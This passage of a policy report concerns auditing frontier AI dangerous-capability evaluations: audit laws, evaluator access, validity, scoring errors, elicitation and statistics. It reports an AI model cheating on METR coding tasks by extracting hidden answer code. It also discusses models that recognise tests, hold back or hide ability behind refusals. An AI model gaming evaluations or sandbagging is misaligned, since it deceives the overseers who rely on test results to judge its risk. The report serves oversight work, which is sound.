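Missing details can change the meaning of a result. OpenAI reported that o3 and the earlier model o1 both scored 59% on a virology troubleshooting test, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used a format with a single correct choice per question. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later tested both models in a harder format that required finding every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed its format, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out, so this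 wasn't concealment. But a reader of the report could not have known that a harder format might show an improvement.

Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models and left out human scores. Reed and colleagues added human scores from other publications and found that the model beat experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. This comparison is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of the virology test, but it is much more worrying than the comparison with earlier Gemini models.

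The study's results depend on the researchers' own standard and on their judgment in scoring, though in most cases two of them scored independently before the group settled disagreements. They also invited the companies to object. They picked companies whose reports were unusually detailed, so reporting in the rest of the industry was probably worse.

Reporting has also improved since then, and OpenAI's report on Astra includes its thresholds. But a reader still can't tell which combination of scores would have led the company to call the model safe.

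### Report contents, retention and redaction

Developers write their own public model reports. The audit laws also require a signed report from an outside auditor, and they differ most in who may see the full version of that report.

| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act compliance audit | FRONTIER Act IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account of the work | Methodology, nature of the information reviewed, names of the audit staff, conflicts of interest | The same | Scope, period, materials, methods, and any limits on the assessment |
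| What the signature certifies | The results of the audit | The same | That the report is accurate with no material omission, and that the IVO was qualified, free of conflicts and followed the regulations |
| Retention | Developer keeps the full report while a frontier model is deployed, plus five years | The same | Developer and IVO keep the full report and supporting materials for at least five years |
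| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | The same, plus "risk-prevention mechanisms" | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, risk-prevention mechanisms, public safety, national security, personal privacy |
| Officials with a right to the full report | None | The Under Secretary | The Under Secretary, and the Attorney General on request |

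The published version of each report must describe and justify its redactions.

The most serious gap is in the evidence behind the compliance audits. Both sets of rules require the developer to keep the audit report, and to keep for five years anything it redacts from published documents. The audit provisions do not require it to keep the prompts, transcripts and abandoned runs that the auditor will want to examine. If the developer's framework doesn't cover record-keeping, staff could delete the transcripts the day after release without breaking any promise. An auditor could criticise this as a weakness in internal controls but could no longer examine the transcripts. California's ten-year rule for registered auditors doesn't solve this, because an auditor can't keep documents that the developer deleted before the audit began.

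Developers could also abuse redaction to hide embarrassing findings. Suppose the auditor writes, "The model refused 20 tasks, and the company counted these as failures." That sentence wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, but it would embarrass the developer. Under the federal bill, the developer might argue that the sentence should be redacted because it reveals a risk-prevention mechanism.

Under the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general could challenge a redaction in an IVO report as too broad. The Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide the challenge, after reading the full report in private if necessary. The compliance audit has no such procedure, but the Under Secretary would at least see what the developer had removed, because a separate clause requires the developer to send her an unredacted copy.

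Illinois officials are in a weaker position because the text from the Illinois General Assembly entitles the state's emergency management agency and attorney general only to a redacted report. They therefore cannot easily judge whether a redaction was excessive. But the law exempts "any unredacted version" in their possession from public-records requests, which suggests that legislators expected them to obtain one sometimes, perhaps during an investigation, though a right to read the full report would be simpler.

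### What each kind of access lets an auditor establish

An auditor who has access to the model can test what it can do. If she can also read the company's documents and talk to its staff, she can find out how the company reached its decision.

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the released model | Whether a repeat gives a similar score, and what the model refuses | Whether refusals hide ability |
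| A version without safeguards | Whether the model can do the tasks it refused | Whether better elicitation would raise the score |
| The model's visible reasoning | Whether a failure looks like ignorance, refusal or lack of effort | Whether the written reasoning matches what happened inside the model |
| Fine-tuning (extra training) | Whether a little training brings out more ability | Whether a real attacker could do the same |
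| Weights and internal activity | Whether the company tested the same model that it released, and whether there are signs of hidden ability | Why the company made its decision |
| Documents and logs | Which tests staff ran, when, and with what results | Whether the developer has supplied everything |
| Staff interviews | Why staff abandoned a run, and who objected to the conclusion | Whether the answers are true |

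In the running example, an auditor who could only query the model would rerun the 100 tasks and notice the refusals. With a version that doesn't refuse, she could find out where the true score lies between 38% and 58%. If that version solved 14 of the 20 refused tasks and the other results stayed the same, the score would be 52%, and the company should have added safeguards. She couldn't learn what happened to runs 1 to 3 by testing the model, so she would need server logs or a conversation with the engineer.

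The evaluator should also test the ordinary version of the model, with its safeguards in place. McCaslin and colleagues note that models with safeguards have sometimes outscored versions without them, possibly because the training that removes refusals also damages other abilities.

An auditor can confirm that a developer tested and released the same model weights without being able to copy them. The developer computes a cryptographic hash of each weights file while the auditor watches. A hash is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file, so if the two hashes match, the weights are identical. The released model may still behave differently from the tested one if the surrounding software differs.

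Illinois grants an auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. For the federal compliance audit, the developer must also provide timely access to "records, personnel, systems, and all other information". The Illinois wording clearly covers transcripts and memos but not access to engineers, and a developer could dispute whether it covers a running model. An Illinois auditor also has to assess internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have enough authority, which is hard to do without talking to staff. The auditor could insist on interviews in the contract and turn down the job if the developer refuses.

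The federal bill also limits access, since the developer must provide only what is reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer could argue that a compliance auditor needs the logs to check whether staff ran the tests, but doesn't need access to the model to rerun them. An IVO would have a stronger claim to the model because it has to judge whether the safeguards are adequate. The bill also requires an IVO, but not a compliance auditor, to describe in its report any material limit on its access.

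### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion with very different grounds for confidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much a reader can rely on an audit. Financial accountants distinguish more simply between "limited" and "reasonable" assurance.

| Level | Duration | Access | Confidence | Feasible now? |
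|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Typically a few weeks | Queries to several versions of one system, and some non-public information about it | Can catch some errors, but relies heavily on what the company provides | Yes, the best current practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the model's internals, extensive internal documents, interviews across several departments, some continuous monitoring | Covers company practices as well as one or more systems, and relies less on the company's word | Yes, a near-term goal for the leading companies |
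| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to the model's internals, more monitoring, authority to examine any area of concern | Can catch subtler errors and begins to address deliberate deception | No |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | A full understanding of the company's systems, computing hardware and governance | Can rule out materially significant deception, well enough to support a treaty | No |

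At AAL-1, an auditor would probably notice the hypothetical developer's 20 refusals when she reran the tasks. She might miss the abandoned runs, because she would see mainly the documents the company chose to give her. At AAL-2, she would have months to interview engineers and compare their accounts with internal files, so she would be much less likely to overlook the gap in the run numbers. But if the company had deliberately given her a weaker model to test, she might need AAL-4 to be confident of detecting the switch.

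An audit's assurance level (AAL) measures confidence in its finding, so an AAL-3 audit could establish very firmly that a company's safeguards are poor. Advertisers will be tempted to treat "AAL-2" as a safety grade, so an audit report should state the level and the conclusion in the same sentence.

Audits at higher levels cost more, take up more of the developer's time and expose more secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest reserving them for cases where a mistake would be especially harmful or where companies have strong reasons to cut corners. They recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for frontier AI in general. That seems low for deciding whether a model could help build a new biological weapon, where a false reassurance could do enormous harm, but few organisations can yet go beyond AAL-1.

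Neither Illinois nor the FRONTIER Act specifies an assurance level. An Illinois auditor might read many of the documents required for AAL-2 and still lack a guaranteed right to query the model, which even AAL-1 includes. The federal compliance audit's access clause is broad enough for AAL-2. The IVO assessment looks more like AAL-3 in duration because access continues, but an IVO would have no general authority to investigate its own concerns. A law could reduce the confusion by requiring every report to state its level and list any access the auditor requested but did not get.

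### Evaluator access under the EU Code

Companies that follow the EU's Code of Practice must give their external evaluators "appropriate" access, a term the Code leaves vague. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) tries to make the term more precise by separating model access, information about the model, and time. It draws on published evaluation reports, existing standards, research on testing methods, and consultation with experts.

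An evaluator can have one of three degrees of access to a model. With black-box access, the evaluator can ask questions and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's reasoning. Grey-box access adds limited information from inside the model, such as log-probabilities, which measure the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. Scores based on log-probabilities can be less noisy than counts of right and wrong answers. White-box access lets the evaluator see all of the model's internal activity and fine-tune the model.

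The study combines model access and information into three access levels, which are separate from the AALs:

| Access level | Model access | Information | Matching phrase in the Code | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | "Best practice" | Minor updates and models with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | "The state of the art" | Significant jumps in capability |
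| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | "More innovative" processes | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the results |

The matching is the researchers' own interpretation. As they describe the Code, access may be appropriate if it meets any one of the three standards, so a developer could claim that AL1 was enough even for a major new model. The advice to use AL1 for low-risk models is also slightly circular, because deeper access can reveal that a model is riskier than it seemed. A safer rule would start with AL2 for each new model family and allow AL1 for later small updates.

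Time may limit evaluators as much as access does. The UK's AI Security Institute and the evaluation company Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. METR had ten business days with Opus 5.5 a year later, but the longest arrangements in the study exceed 20. An evaluator with five days can run ready-made tests, but may have no time to investigate a strange result or write a new test for it.

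The three access levels are less useful for describing an audit than for describing a test of a model, because each higher level gives both more access to the model and more information. The auditor of the invented developer would learn more from old run logs than from the model's internal activity, so she might want black-box access with comprehensive information. None of the three levels provides that combination.

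### The security and trade-secret objection

Developers have good reasons to restrict auditors' access. Anyone who steals the weights of a frontier model can run it without safeguards. An evaluator who can study safety filters learns how to get around them, and one with a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests could misuse it. Even log-probabilities can help a skilled outsider work out a model's size and parts of its design. Auditors who work for several developers may unintentionally carry commercially valuable ideas from one to another. A small safety team may also have to neglect other work while it supervises auditors.

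These risks are a strong argument against publishing everything or sending auditors a copy of the weights. They are a much weaker argument against controlled access, since companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. Charnock and colleagues describe several protections that other industries use:

- On-site rooms where auditors read sensitive documents under supervision, without wireless connections on their own devices.
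- Temporary accounts that expire automatically and open only the files that a particular auditor needs.
- Logs of every file that an auditor opens and every operation she performs.
- Software interfaces that let her study or fine-tune a model without downloading its weights.
- Confidentiality agreements and background checks.

A dedicated contact person at the developer and standard terms for evaluations would reduce the burden on its staff.

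More advanced tools could let auditors check a developer's work while revealing less of its data. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer where two parties can run a calculation without seeing each other's data. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs. Neither tool is yet efficient or convenient enough for routine use on the largest models. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having AI systems summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly. This could help with millions of log entries, but an auditor should be wary of a summary from a system the developer controls.

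Security rules can also make an audit worse. Illinois and the federal compliance audit both let a developer restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of documents. An auditor who reads 400 transcripts and leaves without notes can't check her own findings a week later, and an inspector can't recheck them. The IVO provisions are better because they allow only "reasonable" protocols, with confidentiality rules "narrowly tailored" to trade secrets and business information. A practical compromise would let auditors take full notes but keep them in a sealed archive on the developer's premises. The auditor and the regulator would have a right to return to the archive, and the developer could not alter it.

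Tiered disclosure protects the remaining secrets by giving different readers different versions of a report. Brundage and colleagues would give the full audit report to the company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators, while the public would get a summary or redacted copy. STREAM similarly lets a developer omit a hazardous detail from a model report without losing credit if an independent party sees the detail and publicly attests to it.

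Under these tiers, the public might learn the invented developer's score, the threshold, the number of refusals and missing runs, and one question with the dangerous parts removed. The regulator would also get the unredacted report. The auditor would read all 100 tasks and the surviving answers on site, and the weights would never leave the company's servers. The developer could reasonably keep the laboratory details secret, but it would have no security reason to hide the 20 refusals or the three missing runs.

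## Whether an evaluation measures the capability it is meant to measure

An auditor can have every record of an evaluation and still not know whether its result supports the developer's conclusion. The developer in the running example added no safeguards because its model scored 38%, below the 50% threshold. That decision is justified only if all of these premises are true:

1. The tasks represent the dangerous capability.
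2. The graders marked the answers correctly.
3. The testers got the model to perform at its best.
4. The sample was large enough to rule out a lucky result.
5. A model that scores below 50% is not dangerous.

If an auditor is 90% confident in each of the five premises and thinks they are independent, she should be about 59% confident that all five hold, since 0.9^5 ≈ 0.59. If any premise is false, the model may still be harmless, but the developer hasn't shown that it is.

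Auditors should look hardest for anything that could have lowered a score, because developers usually cite low scores as their reason for adding no safeguards. Poor prompting can hide an ability but rarely creates one, so a high score from a badly prompted model is still a warning. High scores can also be misleading, since leaked answers and cheating can inflate them.

### Tasks and the capability behind them

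*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an AI capability as what social scientists call a construct. Testers can't measure a construct directly, as they could a person's height, so they have to infer it from what they can observe, such as answers to questions. A test has high construct validity if its scores are good evidence about the construct.

A novice trying to make a biological weapon would have to choose a method, get materials, do the laboratory work, and notice and fix mistakes. The developer's 100 tasks cover only fixing mistakes, and only in writing. A model could be mediocre at fixing mistakes but excellent at planning, or could give expert answers that a novice doesn't know how to use. The auditor should therefore ask for the developer's written definition of the capability and list which parts the tasks cover and which they leave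 out.

The auditor should also ask how staff chose the tasks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) used 29 experts to review 445 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI models). Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and more than a quarter took at least some of their tasks from whatever was readily available. The review gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to handle on paper. A good score therefore doesn't predict how well a model will handle larger numbers. Laboratory tasks copied from textbooks could have a similar flaw if textbooks mostly describe the mistakes that are easiest to explain.

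Evaluators can check validity statistically by comparing a test's results with those of other tests. Two tests of the same ability should rank models in a similar order (convergent validity), and tests of different abilities should agree less closely (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly. Capability tests of one ability, such as reasoning, often agreed as closely with tests of another, such as knowledge, as they did with each other. Accuracy on BBQ, a popular test of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like the other bias tests.

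These results are a good reason not to trust labels, but they don't prove that the tests are invalid. Two safety tests may give conflicting results because their designers meant different things by the same word, and a stronger model may be better at everything. Desai and colleagues also left out multi-turn tasks, so their findings are weak evidence about agent tasks. Still, if a developer's biology test ranked models exactly as a general reasoning test did, an auditor should ask what the biology test measured beyond general reasoning.

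A model can also fail a task for a reason unrelated to the capability being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on the computers that control physical machinery (operational technology). The model got stuck in the parts of the simulation that used ordinary IT systems, so AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily show that the model was weak at attacking industrial equipment. A newer version of the model later completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. An auditor can identify this kind of failure only by reading what the model did, which would also uncover the 20 refusals in the running example.

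### Scoring errors, leaked answers and cheating

Even careful experts write faulty tests. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In June 2026 Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, published a corrected version. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. According to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a post on a digital agency's blog, models' scores rose after the correction but their ranking stayed broadly the same.

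If that is right, a faulty test can still show which of two models is better, but it is unreliable for deciding whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold. Suppose the answer key in the running example was wrong on 15 of the 100 tasks, and the model answered 12 of those correctly but got no credit. If the rest of the marking was sound, the model's score should have been 50%, and the company should have added safeguards.

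SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects, had some errors that raised scores and others that lowered them. Automatic tests check whether a model's solution works. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that a model's ability to complete such tasks on its own was a key part of the "Medium" risk level for autonomy in the company's framework at the time.

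OpenAI later audited 138 of the tasks, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, and the unaudited tasks may contain more. Some automatic tests made capable models look worse by requiring a detail that the task never mentioned, such as the name of a new function, or by checking for features that the task had not asked for.

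Leaked answers raised scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original solution or exact wording of some tasks, so it had probably seen them in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning showed that it remembered a detail from the software's release notes that the task description had left out. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

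Neither benchmark measures weapons capability, but many outsiders have studied both closely. A company's private tests, which few outsiders have seen, are unlikely to have far fewer mistakes. An auditor should have independent experts answer a random sample of the tasks without seeing the answer key, then examine every disagreement. If 42% of a large set of problems were faulty, a random sample of 10 would have about a 99.6% chance (1 − 0.58^10) of containing at least one. The auditor should also look closely at tasks that every model fails, regrade a sample of any answers that an AI system graded, and check whether the model can recite the tasks from memory.

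Cheating is harder to score because the developer has to decide what it means. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden code that showed the expected answer.

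| METR's treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's behavior was the same in all three cases. The two higher estimates are also extrapolations far beyond the longest tasks in the test, which take about a day. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

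Counting cheating as failure is sensible when the question is whether a model can do a day's programming, because stealing the answer doesn't show that it can. But this rule may underestimate the model, which might have solved the task honestly if it couldn't cheat. In a cyber evaluation, breaking into the grading system could be the most worrying result. An auditor should check that the developer chose its rule before seeing the scores, and should ask for the result under each reasonable alternative. If the alternatives lead to different safety decisions, the developer shouldn't rely on only one.

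### Elicitation

In a hypothetical evaluation, a developer gives a model 100 tasks with a standard prompt, no tools and one attempt at each task. An auditor could find out how much these conditions affect the score by improving the test one step at a time. The model refuses 20 tasks and solves 38 of the other 80, or 47.5%. If it did about as well on the 20 it refused, a version that doesn't refuse would solve another 9 or 10.

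| Change to the test | Extra tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | None | 38% |
| Use a version that does not refuse | 9 | 47% |
| Add web search and a library of laboratory manuals | 6 | 53% |
| Allow five attempts at each unsolved task, and let the model choose its best answer | 7 | 60% |

An auditor who stopped after removing the model's refusals would agree with the developer that the score was below 50%. The score rises above 50% when the model also has search and manuals, which any novice can get. Most of the increase comes from giving the model ordinary help, and its weights stay much the same throughout.

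AISI's cyber tests, for example, limit each attempt at one set of tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that AISI can compare models over several years. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this limit and the simple software AISI uses to run the models understate what the models can do. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within the limit. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt. AISI allowed 100 million tokens in its larger attack simulations, and the models were still making progress when they reached that limit.

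AISI had a good reason for the limit, because without it the models succeed too often for anyone to calculate a time horizon. But a test suitable for tracking progress can be a poor way to find the most a model can do. The best evidence of strong elicitation is a graph of scores against effort. If the score has stopped rising as testers add time, attempts and tools, the model may be near its maximum. If the score is still rising, the developer has measured only a lower bound on the model's capability.

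An auditor should check which prompts, tools and budgets the testers tried, and whether they stopped because the score had levelled off or because time ran out. She should compare this effort with what the company does to get high scores for its advertising. If a company gives its model 50 attempts at a mathematics contest and one at a dangerous biology test, it should have to explain the difference.

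Stronger elicitation can make a test less realistic. If testers train a model on hundreds of similar laboratory tasks, they may teach it the skill rather than reveal one it already had. That would be a fair test of a model whose weights the developer plans to publish, because an attacker could do the same training, but it would be less relevant to a model that customers can only query through the company's servers. The auditor should therefore judge the testers' effort against the attacker the developer is worried about. If the testers fail to raise a score, that doesn't prove that nobody else could.

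### Sample size and repeated attempts

Even with perfect tasks and strong elicitation, the score depends partly on which tasks the developer happened to choose and on how the model happened to answer. If the 100 tasks are a random sample of all tasks of this kind, a simple formula gives a 95% confidence interval:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of tasks. For the running example,

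0.38 ± 1.96 × √(0.38 × 0.62/100) ≈ 0.38 ± 0.095

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 48%. If the whole exercise were repeated many times with new tasks, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Because the upper end is just below the 50% threshold, bad luck in the sampling probably doesn't explain why the model missed it. The refusals and weak elicitation are much more serious problems. If the score had been 42%, the interval would have reached about 52%, and a model with a true rate above the threshold could have scored below it by chance alone.

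Running the same 100 tasks again can remove only some of the uncertainty in the score. Suppose that scores on these tasks vary between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, the figure used earlier for the missing runs. Averaging a very large number of runs would remove that variation, but not the variation due to the choice of tasks. The interval would shrink from about 9.5 points on each side to about 5.4. To narrow it further, the developer would need more tasks.

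Many dangerous-capability evaluations have far fewer than 100 tasks, and the results are easy to misread when the model never succeeds. Suppose a model fails a task in all 30 attempts. If its true success rate were 10%, the chance of seeing no success would be 0.9^30, or about 4%. The 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is therefore close to 10%, not zero. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 attempts without a success.

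A small success rate can matter a great deal if an attacker can keep trying. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts would still have about a 21% chance of failing all 30 tests. Over 20 independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^20 ≈ 0.64

So a developer could honestly report no successes for a model that gives a patient attacker better than even odds.

That calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If the average of 5% comes from a model that always solves 5 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 95, repeated attempts add nothing. An attacker must also be able to recognise success. In hacking this is often easy, since the attacker either gets into the system or doesn't. In biology, finding out which of 20 different answers is right could take months of laboratory work. The auditor should ask for the results of each attempt at each task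 to check whether repeated attempts help.

Ten attempts per model can be too few to show which of two models is more capable, as results from AISI's main attack simulation illustrate. In "The Last Ones", a model has to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and the newer version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10. The exact 95% confidence intervals for these success rates, about 7% to 65% and 26% to 88%, overlap considerably. If the two versions were equally capable and had nine successes between them, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 37% of the time.

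The move from 30% to 60% is weak evidence by itself that the newer version was stronger, though it doesn't show that the two versions were equally good. The newer one also completed Cooling Tower, which the older one had not, so AISI's view that it was stronger is reasonable. Measuring partial progress gives more information from the same number of attempts. AISI reports that the first version of Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in that test. But the steps aren't 32 separate experiments, because the test doesn't measure how a model stuck at one step would do at a later one.

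Only 16% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. An auditor should look for an uncertainty interval, the method used to calculate it, and evidence that the developer chose the number of attempts in advance. If staff kept testing until they liked the result, an interval calculated in the usual way is misleading. Charnock and colleagues point out that limits on how often outside evaluators can query a released model may prevent them from collecting enough data for statistically significant results.

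### Thresholds, baselines and real danger

The threshold connects a score to the world outside the test, and it may be the weakest part of the argument. Developers often base it on a human baseline, which is how well people do on the same test. A baseline makes the score easier to interpret, but it has its own sampling error. For example, OpenAI's baseline for TroubleshootingBench came from only twelve experts. OpenAI set the threshold for most of its High-level biology tests at the experts' 80th percentile. If the twelve were a random sample of all experts, there is about a 91% chance that the true 80th percentile lies somewhere in the range of the top six scores.

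The auditor should check who the human test-takers were, whether they had the same tools and enough time, and whether they had a reason to try hard. She should also check whether the developer measured their performance or estimated it. AISI timed experts on a little over a third of its shorter cyber tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

Matching experts on a written test is also different from helping a novice in a laboratory. The best evidence on this difference comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the largest public trial of its kind. From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model the steps needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 77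 of them to have the internet and leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to have the internet without AI. Everyone had up to 39 four-hour sessions, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

The preregistered main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

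The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not let most novices complete this work in eight weeks, since 73 of the 77 people with AI failed. But it doesn't rule out an effect, because the 95% interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

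In a later analysis, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit and probably rules out a very large one. It is weaker evidence than the main measure because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished. The AI group also got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but this is weaker evidence than 22 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step of a task must have passed the earlier ones.

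A developer couldn't use this trial to show that a 2026 model is safe. The models were older, the participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. The researchers say the results may not be suitable for estimating the worst case. But the laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, which made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker. Experts might gain much more from AI because they can tell a good answer from a bad one, or they might not need it.

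The trial suggests that a model can beat experts on written biology tests and still give novices only modest practical help. A threshold at the level of a good expert may therefore be cautious for novices, but one trial of older models isn't enough to justify raising it. A larger trial would be expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 5% to 10% with the usual two-sided test, researchers would need about 435 people in each group. A better trial could measure the help more precisely, but someone would still have to decide how much is acceptable, and Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how much extra help to novices counts as meaningful.

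The same gap exists in cyber evaluations. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model started with network access and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to their networks. That result can't establish whether a model meets a threshold for attacking hardened targets.

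Epoch AI describes an argument from some sceptics that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch didn't cause a catastrophe. This is a fair warning against treating a high score as a prediction of disaster, but it is weak evidence that the capability is harmless, because safeguards may have worked or attackers may have needed more time. A developer that relies on a threshold should state which real outcome the threshold stands for, what evidence connects the two, and what result would make the developer change the threshold.

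### Whether the science is too young for mandatory rules

The objection that AI audits lack accepted standards is strongest against rules on validity, because experts still disagree about how to produce a valid evaluation. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that models are changing faster than the methods for testing them. Bean and colleagues likewise say that the science of evaluating language models is at an early stage.

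SWE-bench Verified supports this objection. In 2024 it was respected, and three experts had checked every task. If a law had required developers to use it, they would still have had to report the results in 2026, after OpenAI had concluded that higher scores no longer meant better programming. A legal pass mark could also give a poor test more authority than it deserves, and would give developers a strong reason to train their models to pass it.

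A law can require good evidence without choosing the test, so it doesn't depend on agreement about the ideal biology test. It could make developers report the uncertainty in each result, repeat their automated tests, show how the score changes with more effort, and disclose any scoring choice that would change the decision. Brundage and colleagues would similarly let auditors choose methods and set their own measures, rather than only check the company's. Under their proposal, each finding would state its assumptions and the conditions under which it remains valid, and would lapse when those no longer held.

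Under such rules, the hypothetical developer would have had to report that its 38% score had a sampling interval of 28% to 48%, that the model had refused 20 tasks, and that the score rose above 50% with search and manuals. Even without a settled science of biological risk, readers could then see that the score was a poor basis for deciding not to add safeguards.

A stated interval covers only the errors included in its calculation. An interval of 28% to 48% would be badly misleading if the model could reach 60% with better elicitation. Statistics also can't show that the tasks test the wrong thing. Auditors would still have to argue about that in words, and they would need biologists and security experts to judge the tasks. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise matching each role in the development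 team.

A developer could also admit that a score is very uncertain and release the model anyway. To prevent this, a law could require developers to treat a model as having crossed the threshold whenever the plausible range of scores includes it. With a threshold of 50%, a model would have to score about 40% or less on a 100-task test to avoid extra safeguards, or about 45% or less on a 400-task test. Developers would have a reason to build larger tests, though some harmless models would get safeguards they didn't need.

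Repeating tests also costs money. Ten attempts at AISI's simulation can use a billion tokens, and running a new laboratory trial for every model would be impractical. Rules could reasonably require developers to repeat automated tests but let them rely on earlier human trials if they explain why the results still apply. The objection is therefore a good argument against writing particular tests or pass marks into law, but a weak argument against requiring developers to show how uncertain their results are.

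## Whether results from testing hold for the model in use

A well-designed dangerous-capability evaluation can still mislead, because customers don't use a model under test conditions and it may behave differently in real work. Suppose the invented developer had fixed every fault in its laboratory test and the model had fairly scored 38%. If the company then trained the model for another three weeks and let customers run 500 copies of it together, the score would not describe the system customers were using.

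Test results can describe what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it attacks systems outside its task. Differences between testing and use affect both kinds of result, but not always in the same direction.

| Source of the gap | Which way the error runs | What an audit can require |
|---|---|---|
| A different version of the model | Usually understates ability, because later versions tend to be stronger | Proof that the tested and released weights match, and a new test after changes |
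| Different tools or safeguards | Missing tools understate ability; missing safeguards overstate the danger of the public product | Results with and without safeguards, using the tools that customers have |
| Many copies working together | Understates ability | A test with as many cooperating copies as real users could run |
| A test environment set up wrongly | Either way | Checks of the tasks and the network before the test, and live monitoring during it |
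| A model that recognises the test or holds back | Usually makes the model look weaker or safer, but sometimes more dangerous | A measure of recognition beside each result, and a comparison with monitored use |

### Versions, tools and safeguards

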